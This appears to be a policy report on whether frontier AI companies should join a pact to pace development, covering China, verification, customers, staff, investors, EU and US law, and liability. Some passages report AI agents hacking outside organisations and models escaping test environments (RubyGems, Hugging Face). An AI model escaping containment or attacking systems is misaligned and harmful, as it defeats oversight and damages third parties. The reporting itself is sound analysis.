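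Parrack makes the most detailed case that the United States can slow down without falling behind China. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, the American laboratory could keep level while working at a little over half its full speed, and use the rest of its computing power for safety, security and customers. Parrack recognises that the advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not.

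He also argues that the lead is smaller than it looks as long as China can steal the models behind it. A spy who copies a model's weights gains months of progress overnight, and the leading laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state. This makes some delays easier to justify on competitive grounds. Anthropic spent part of its six weeks protecting its weights, which may preserve more of its lead than the delay used up.

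The national lead does not determine how many customers an individual company would lose by slowing down. The United States could stay well ahead of China while one American developer lost its price-conscious customers to Chinese models. Another developer, which sells mainly to governments and banks that would never buy a Chinese model, might lose almost no customers.

An agreement with China would help all the companies. According to ABC News, Amodei argues that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would do little harm to either country's strategic position. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. So far the US and Chinese governments have got no further than a hotline for reporting incidents.

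### Cheating and verification

In the two-company example, with a 20% chance of ruin, a company gains 56 − 47.04 = 8.96 by secretly racing while its rival slows down. If the rival has a 50% chance of detecting the cheating, the penalty must be above 17.92 for cheating to lose on average.

Catching cheating early also deters it, because the rival can start racing too. Suppose the expected value of cheating falls steadily from 56 if nobody ever finds out to 40 if the rival finds out at once. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than 44% of the pact's term. Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result in a version of their model where companies see each other's progress only after a delay. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can survive a short delay but may collapse if the delay is too long. If a company takes six months to notice that its rival is racing, and safety advances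 half as fast as racing, the rival has already built a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay, because they would see a model before its release. Besides hidden training runs, evaluators would need to check whether a company was keeping its best model for internal use or describing work on capabilities as work on safety. Amodei's waiting period would be particularly hard to check, since staff might use the same new model for both kinds of research on the same day. Evaluators would need records of who used which model and for what. Anthropic already plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work, and a pact could require its members to do the same.

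### What a company loses by declining

A company loses most by declining when its refusal stops the pact. In the two-company example, with a 20% chance of ruin, a refusal that leaves both companies racing lowers each one's expected payoff by 7.04, from 47.04 to 40. If the rival would have slowed down anyway, the company that refuses gains 8.96. An invited company should therefore find out whether the others would go ahead without it.

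If they would, a company outside the pact could still miss out on safety information. Suppose five members each discover three different serious failures a year and share them. Each member learns of 15, while an outsider learns of its own three plus whatever the members publish. They may publish a lot, since companies already disclose some incidents and describe many safety methods in papers. But nobody can safely publish the details of an attack that still works. Members might share those details privately, while an outsider might first learn of the attack when someone uses it on a customer's systems.

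A company that stays out also has no say in the standards. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would decide which models need evaluation, and their choices can shift the burden from one company to another. A rule based on how much computing power went into a model falls mainly on the biggest spenders, while one based on what the model can do also covers a smaller company with efficient methods. A two-month test is much easier to manage for a company that releases one big model a year than for one that releases a big model every quarter.

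Nobody can yet say how large these losses are, because the authority has not started work. A company may be able to avoid them without agreeing to slow down. It could offer to join the standards body and the exchange of incident reports, but decline any limit on pace until enough rivals have accepted one.

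## How do customers, staff and investors judge companies that join or refuse?

Most Americans say they want AI companies to slow down, but few seem to choose a chatbot on that basis. Staff pay closer attention, and they can hurt a company faster by leaving. Investors have so far been willing to buy shares in a developer that calls for a slowdown, perhaps because the company is still growing very quickly. A board should ask how each group would react to a pact, because a decision that pleases one may annoy another.

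### What the public says

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

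In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

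The public seems to strongly support pacing AI development, but not necessarily through a pact that companies run themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. People who distrust these leaders may not be reassured by their promises to supervise one another. An outside evaluator with real access to the companies would come closer to what the public says it wants.

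How a company explains its decision could also matter. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A company that justifies a pact by citing extinction may therefore start to sound partisan, whereas most people in both parties already agree that AI is moving too fast.

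### Why opinions may not predict purchases

About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, although majorities think AI is advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). AI also ranks low among people's priorities. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name AI.

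Someone can reasonably want every company to slow down and still want the best model in the meantime, since one cancelled subscription will not change how fast AI advances. Many people also use whichever model their employer pays for. If all the leading developers join the same pact, or all refuse, an unhappy customer cannot switch to one that chose differently.

Businesses spent more on AI after the alarming public statements of September. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by customers of Ramp, which manages business expenses, rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. Spending might have grown faster without the warnings.

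### What customers did after the Pentagon dispute

The best evidence on customers comes from a dispute about military uses of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, as Kahn (2026) reported.

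Some consumers reacted immediately. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day on 28 February, and that US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the 27th and another 51% on the 28th. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store.

Most ChatGPT users stayed. By the Sunday, ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2% below the previous week, though visits to its website were down 17%. Claude's daily users grew about 27% over the three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. If that ratio held in the United States, Claude's gain was equal to less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users. A small company can therefore grow quickly by attracting users whose loss barely affects a larger rival.

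Claude kept gaining paying customers after the dispute faded from the news. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports card data from about 28 million American consumers, showing that the number paying for Claude rose roughly 75% between January and mid-May. But the steepest rise was from late January through February, so much of that rise came before the designation. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) attributes the surge to new products and viral marketing as well as the clash with the Pentagon.

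Email receipts show a similar pattern. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracked Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. The second group was under 6% of the sample, so the difference is about 0.4% of ChatGPT's subscribers. YipitData cautions that the data do not show that Claude caused people to leave. The receipts also can't show what anyone thought of the Pentagon.

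Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, even though the government had called the company a security risk. In April it reached 34.4% and passed OpenAI's share, which fell to 32.3%. The growth partly continued an existing trend, since Anthropic had also set a record for monthly growth in February. Over half of the businesses that used either company used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). These businesses could move spending from one to the other without cancelling either, and adoption figures would not show it.

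The episode shows that a company can defy the government on principle without losing its customers. It is much weaker evidence about pacts, because Anthropic refused two uses of its models but did not delay a product or accept outside checks. The story was also easy to follow, since one company refused and its main rival signed on the same day. A disagreement over which evaluation results should trigger a pause would be much harder to explain, and customers would probably notice that a model was late before they learned why.

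### Staff

More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed the July statement on pacing. Nolan gives no breakdown by company, so we can't tell whether signatories made up a large share of any one workforce. Senior signatories at more than one company shared the concern. Signing was fairly safe for employees, since several bosses had signed too.

An employee who resigns gives up much more. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. But he considered current models low-risk and stayed. Employees who share a fear about AI can still disagree about whether working at the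 same company makes things better.

Coxon's resignation may not have prompted Amodei's first pacing essay, which appeared days later. Amodei gave other reasons for writing it and had already signed the July statement.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to the news site Digital Market Reports. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people took this advice, the companies would lose some of the staff best able to make a pact work, including those who could tell an evaluator where to look.

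Two resignations do not show that many people are leaving, and nobody has published figures on how a company's position on pacing affects recruitment. Amodei believes that safety practices help Anthropic hire, but as its chief executive he is not a neutral source.

Earlier cases suggest that staff have most influence when many of them act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days.

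The OpenAI case is a warning to directors that staff do not always favour caution. The employees wanted their chief executive back, and many had shares they expected to sell soon. Employees could revolt over a pact that threatened the value of their shares, just as they could over a refusal to join one.

### Investors

OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. According to Berkowitz, Altman told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company. He gave the interview on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay did not prompt the decision. Altman's explanation shows what he expects from public shareholders, not how they would behave. Companies also postpone share offerings for financial reasons, which they are less willing to publicise.

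The statements of 12 September are a poor test of how investors react. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. Alphabet did, but 12 September was a Saturday, and by Monday its share price also reflected its advertising business and other news since Friday.

Anthropic's own offering came two months later, on 19 November. It sold about $81 billion of shares, and by the end of the day the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. Its last private funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Calling for a slowdown clearly had not stopped investors from buying its shares. But they may have bought them for the company's rapid growth, or because they did not expect it to slow down much. The rise in its share price after Amodei disclosed the six-week training delay is slightly better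 evidence that investors will accept a slowdown, since by then the company had actually delayed training.

Professional investors can see safety as both a protection and a cost. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told Morningstar that a model going rogue could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. He also advised investors to watch for signs that stronger safeguards might delay products or limit how Anthropic makes money from its best models. He thought Anthropic should have more to say than almost any other AI company because safety is central to its brand. For the same reason, it probably has more to lose if people stop believing its safety promises.

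Staff warnings can also become a problem for investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) responded to the September resignation with a satirical list of risk factors for an AI company's share prospectus. One risk was that employees might terrify the public on social media and leave if the company tried to stop them. A real board could have to choose between tolerating such posts and risking the loss of staff just before a share sale.

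Shareholders have voted on AI proposals at other technology companies. In 2024, about 37% of votes at Apple supported a request for a report on its use of AI. At Amazon that year, about a tenth supported a proposal for a board committee on AI risk, similar to what the White House accord now calls for from its signatories. Neither proposal concerned a pact or a limit on the pace of AI development. Outside shareholders could not force either on Meta or Alphabet, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most at Alphabet.

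Proxy advisers, which recommend how large investors should vote, have been cautious. Glass Lewis's policy, introduced for 2025 meetings, is generally not to oppose directors over AI oversight unless there has been a serious incident. If poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, the firm may recommend voting against the directors responsible. Declining a pact would therefore be unlikely to lead Glass Lewis to oppose a company's directors unless a serious incident followed.

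### Is a pact self-serving?

David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government or be suspected of regulatory capture. The challenge was shrewd because he could call them insincere if they waited for a law, but they risked an antitrust suit like *Buist* if they acted together without one.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a July opinion article, makes the capture argument in more detail. Amodei wanted the federal government to be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. The article argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, that complicated rules would burden a ten-person start-up much more than Anthropic, and that restrictions on open-source models would push their users towards companies like Anthropic. It also objects to Amodei's support for chip export controls, which it blames for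 encouraging China to build a stronger chip industry.

The point about start-ups depends on who has to take the tests. A ten-person start-up does not normally train a frontier model, and a company that can afford to train one can probably afford to have it tested. The point about open-source models is stronger, because a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. The same test could therefore be a much greater obstacle for that developer than for a company that sells access online.

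Critics also suspect the companies of using fear as marketing, because a warning that AI could take over the internet makes the product sound powerful. The executives' warnings have not made the public trust them. Similar warnings also come from people with much less to gain commercially, including Bengio, who is an academic, and Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic. This makes the danger harder to dismiss as advertising, though it does not prove that the executives are sincere.

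A more ordinary motive for joining is self-interest. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A company that feared such a law would find a voluntary pact attractive, even if its leaders also believed the pact would make AI safer.

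The sacrifices a proposal requires of the company making it are better evidence of its motives than what its leaders say. Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators is hard to explain as an attempt to block competitors, because the company gives up some secrecy whether or not a rival accepts them too. A common limit on the pace of development is more suspicious, because it favours the leader. A company that wants to be believed could make the sacrifices it can lawfully make alone, let outsiders publish what they find, and support membership terms that smaller rivals can meet.

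### Refusing, joining without acting, and leaving

Refusing a pact is probably the least damaging of the three before an accident. Zuckerberg, for example, opposed the earlier public-private standards body and still signed the White House accord. A company can also limit the damage by publishing its reasons for refusing and its own safety measures. But after an accident, critics could easily blame the refusal, and the company would have to show that the pact would not have prevented the harm.

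A company that joins a pact but doesn't act on it looks better at first than one that refuses, but can later be judged much more harshly. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products", and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. The team's staff knew whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, though customers had no way to check.

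*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) similarly found in experiments that people judged a company more hypocritical when it announced high standards and then broke them than when it behaved badly first and announced the standards afterwards. Companies that announce a pact before acting on it risk that judgement if they later break it. However, the experiments measured attitudes, and the customer data from 2026 suggest that attitudes may have only a small effect on sales.

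The harm to a company from leaving a pact depends heavily on how it leaves. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause three days before the government's designation, and by the end of that week Claude was at the top of the app charts. Consumers had either not noticed the broken promise or cared more about the Pentagon. People who follow AI safety closely objected most, and Anthropic recruits many of its researchers from that group.

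A company that leaves a joint pact would also face angry rivals, especially if its departure ended the pact. It could defend leaving more easily if the pact had set out the grounds in advance. For example, if the terms let a member leave when an evaluator confirms that a rival has cheated, a company that leaves for that reason has kept its word. Few people will believe a company that cites "changed circumstances" when it leaves a week before a profitable launch.

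## How do regulators and courts treat companies that sign and companies that refuse?

The best comparison is the European Union's voluntary safety code, which most leading AI developers signed in 2025. xAI signed part of it, and Meta refused. Signing has made it easier for a company to show that it follows the law, but has not prevented scrutiny from regulators. American regulators have no similar arrangement for members of a safety pact, but courts and agencies can use a pact's standards as evidence against both members and non-members.

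### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as losing control of a model, and to report serious incidents. These requirements apply to any company that supplies such a model in the EU, whether or not the company has signed anything. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to comply. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

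Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that signs the EU's code of practice can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission then concentrates on checking that the company keeps to the code. If the company still breaks the law, the Commission may reduce the fine because of the commitments it has carried out. But signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, because only official EU technical standards can do that.

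A company that does not sign must report its own safety measures and explain how they satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. The Commission warned that it may also ask such a company more often for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how the company works.

Signing is a fairly light commitment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission would treat signatories that needed time to carry out every measure as acting in good faith. A senior executive can sign for the company, but its directors have work to do afterwards. The safety chapter requires a developer to decide who oversees, manages and monitors systemic risk, and who checks that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026)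 explains that the developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, under the supervision of its management bodies.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta may also have been thinking of its open-weight models, which it cannot withdraw once published. Refusing to sign did not solve that problem, because the act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

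xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the act and the code would badly harm innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the act's transparency and copyright requirements. A company invited into an industry pact could ask for the same choice, accepting common tests, for example, but not a limit on pace.

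### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, require safety measures and order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $200 billion, roughly Meta's in 2025, the maximum is $6 billion. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its powers where those are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

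The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most of the questions were about copyright, but the Commission also asked some leading developers about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor their models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name those developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes her as saying the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. That dialogue evidently helped those companies, and a company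 can talk to the regulator without signing.

The two companies under the most visible pressure, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed the code. In October the EU was investigating them over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). It also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

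OpenAI had also failed to file a report that the act required. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in May the company's models had escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Missing a report is awkward for a signatory because the Commission has agreed to judge signatories by how well they follow the code.

Press accounts of the incident inquiry name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. Meta could have received a confidential request, so its absence from these accounts is only weak evidence that refusing the code has not harmed it.

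xAI's main difficulty in Brussels comes from another law. In late 2025 and early 2026 people used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images and spread them on X. At least 23,000 of the images showed children, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, so xAI's signature on the AI code is little help.

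Regulators may take a long time to impose fines. None of the early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after the Commission opened the case.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Commission can use its strongest powers on a model still in testing. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties begin when a large pre-training run starts. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the act is a product law built around "placing on the market", and a model that escapes during a test has not been sold to anyone. A pact with embedded evaluators would avoid this uncertainty, because its members would have agreed to let outsiders examine unreleased models.

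### Industry standards as evidence of care

A pact can affect a company's liability even if no regulator recognises it. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows why a company can't rely on common practice alone. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court found these tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide which precautions are necessary.

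If the members of a pact all run a particular test before releasing a model, someone injured by an outsider's model could cite the pact as evidence that a careful company would have run the test. A member that ran it would have a good argument in its defence, but a jury could still decide that the whole industry was testing too little. This is a real risk with a new standards body, whose first rules may reflect whatever its founders could agree on.

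In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. With invented numbers, suppose a precaution cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%:

- Expected harm prevented: (2% − 1%) × $5 billion = $50 million
- Cost of an extra test: $20 million, so skipping it is negligent
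- Cost of a six-week delay if rivals carry on: $400 million in lost business, so refusing to delay is not negligent
- Cost of the same delay if rivals also wait: $30 million, so refusing to delay is negligent

A precaution that would have been too expensive for one company alone can therefore become legally reasonable under a pact. A claimant might argue that a company that refused the pact had turned down a cheap way to prevent the accident. No court has accepted that argument for AI, and juries rarely get figures this clear. Claimants would also have to prove that the missing precaution caused their loss, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

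The organisation that sets a standard can be liable too. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a patient had contracted HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984. The association, whose standards most blood banks followed, had opposed a screening test that was already available. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed the patient a duty of care, and upheld a verdict that made it 30% responsible. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a similar claim if it resisted a useful test because its members disliked the cost.

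In the EU, careful conduct is less of a defence. Under new rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a software maker may have to compensate someone injured by its defective product even if it was not negligent. A manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. Gori asked whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

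### Safety promises and the FTC

The FTC enforces antitrust law and also protects consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, including claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The agency presumes that an explicit claim matters to customers. A company could try to rebut that presumption with evidence that few people choose an AI model for its safety record.

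In January 2014, twelve companies settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that they had kept claiming to belong to the US–EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary privacy programme, after their certifications had lapsed. An AI company that left a pact but kept the members' badge on its website would be making the same kind of false claim.

How a company words a promise affects its legal risk. "We test every model under the authority's rules before release" is easy to check, and a company that secretly skips a test has broken it. Saying "We take safety seriously" commits a company to almost nothing. A company can change its policy, as Anthropic did openly with its promise to pause, but it should then stop advertising the old one.

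The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It normally gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating the resulting order.

A company that refuses a pact makes fewer promises, but the FTC can still hold it to what it says about its own safety measures. Even when a company has broken no promise, the FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

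### Duties that refusing a pact does not remove

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a company that refused a pact might still have to explain what it does about the pact's standards.

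New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the payments news site The Paypers. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state required when the bill passed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

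Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has been stolen, and the theft is a reportable incident in New York, California and the EU. The developer must tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. If it has signed the EU code, it must also tell the Commission by 6 March, because the code allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The laws define incidents differently. California counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report an escape like the one at Hugging Face to California.

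The state fines are tiny for a frontier developer. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of $50 billion in revenue. But directors are not allowed to break the law because the fine is cheaper than complying, as the *Massey* case shows. Evidence that a company ignored a reporting duty would also help anyone suing it after an accident.

Under these laws, a large developer saves much less by refusing to join a standards body. It still has to write a framework, report incidents and, under Illinois law, pay an auditor. It may avoid paying for extra tests before release, and it keeps control of its development schedule, which these laws do not restrict. The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws, so a court or Congress might remove some of these duties.

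Voluntary standards can become compulsory. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks. California law now requires such frameworks from large developers. The European Commission can give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU, which could make Meta follow a code it refused to sign. A company that joins a pact early may help write the text on which a later law is based.

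By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a pacing pact. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

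### When a safety position angers the government

Anthropic has had three serious conflicts with the federal government in 2026. None was about a pact, and the evidence that the company's safety position caused the conflict is strong only in the first case.

A dispute over Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Courts have since reached conflicting conclusions about the two designations. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear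 the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The California ruling supports the claim that the government retaliated, but it does not settle why the government made the other designation. OpenAI said its own Pentagon deal respected similar limits, which suggests that officials objected to Anthropic's public defiance as much as to the limits themselves. But OpenAI also accepted contract terms that Anthropic had rejected, so the two companies were not in the same position.

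A pact that banned certain military uses of AI could easily lead to the same dispute. A pact about testing gives the Pentagon less to object to, but the appeals court's reasoning could still cause problems, because a developer that can pause or restrict its models can influence them. If evaluation results trigger a pause, an outsider could also help decide when the developer uses that power. A company that sells to the military should find out before signing whether a pause would cover models the military already uses.

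In the second conflict, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis on Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

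The request to OpenAI suggests that officials had a wider concern about powerful models, and the withdrawal alone does not show that they were punishing Anthropic for its views. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it treated the two companies alike. Officials could also cite a developer's own warnings as grounds for holding back its model, but there is no public evidence that they did so in June.

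The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

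The inquiry is unlikely to be a response to the companies' calls for a slowdown, because it began in the summer and Amodei did not publish his essay until September. The companies' safety incidents are a more ordinary explanation. Some may still suspect a link because the FTC's chairman has been openly suspicious of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

The political risk may soon change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys Uuk cites from the Financial Times. A company that stayed out of a pact to please the administration might have to explain itself to congressional committees that want stricter safety rules. The administration will still control the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, so a company that pleases one branch of government could annoy the other.

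### What signing changes

Signing the EU code changes how officials inspect a company. Joining an industry pact would do so only if a regulator agreed to accept membership as evidence of compliance. No American regulator has agreed to this for the planned standards authority. Its founders could ask New York or California to accept its incident reports, or Illinois to accept its auditors. If a state agreed, members would avoid doing the same work twice.

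A pact would also create new records. An evaluator's report might help a member prove that it acted carefully, but regulators and people who sue the company can demand the report. A company that refuses the pact avoids that report but will still have its own test results, staff emails and, from 2028, an Illinois audit.

Whether or not a company signs, the FTC can issue a subpoena, the European Commission can recall a model and an injured person can sue. Members must still follow state law and can still face antitrust claims. A company that mainly wants simpler inspections in Europe can sign the EU code without making any agreement with its rivals, and can withdraw if the code no longer suits it.

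## What does one company's accident do to the rest, and whose losses may directors count?

A company that stays out of a pact can still be hurt by its rivals' accidents. In earlier industries, one company's disaster brought stricter rules and more expensive borrowing for the others, although their share prices fell much less than that of the company at fault. Directors may count these losses because their own company bears them. They have less freedom to count harm to everyone else, which is partly why Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual legal structures.

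### How the harm spreads

Buyers often can't tell a careful company from a careless one. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year and a fifth has a 6% chance. A customer who doesn't know which is which will treat each of them as having the average chance, 2%. After an accident, the customer may also decide that the technology is more dangerous than it seemed. Jean Bélanger, who led Canada's chemical producers' association, worried in 1991 that a mistake by one paint company would produce headlines about chemicals in general. Kernaghan Webb's *Voluntary Codes* quotes him as saying that "we will all be tarred by the same brush".

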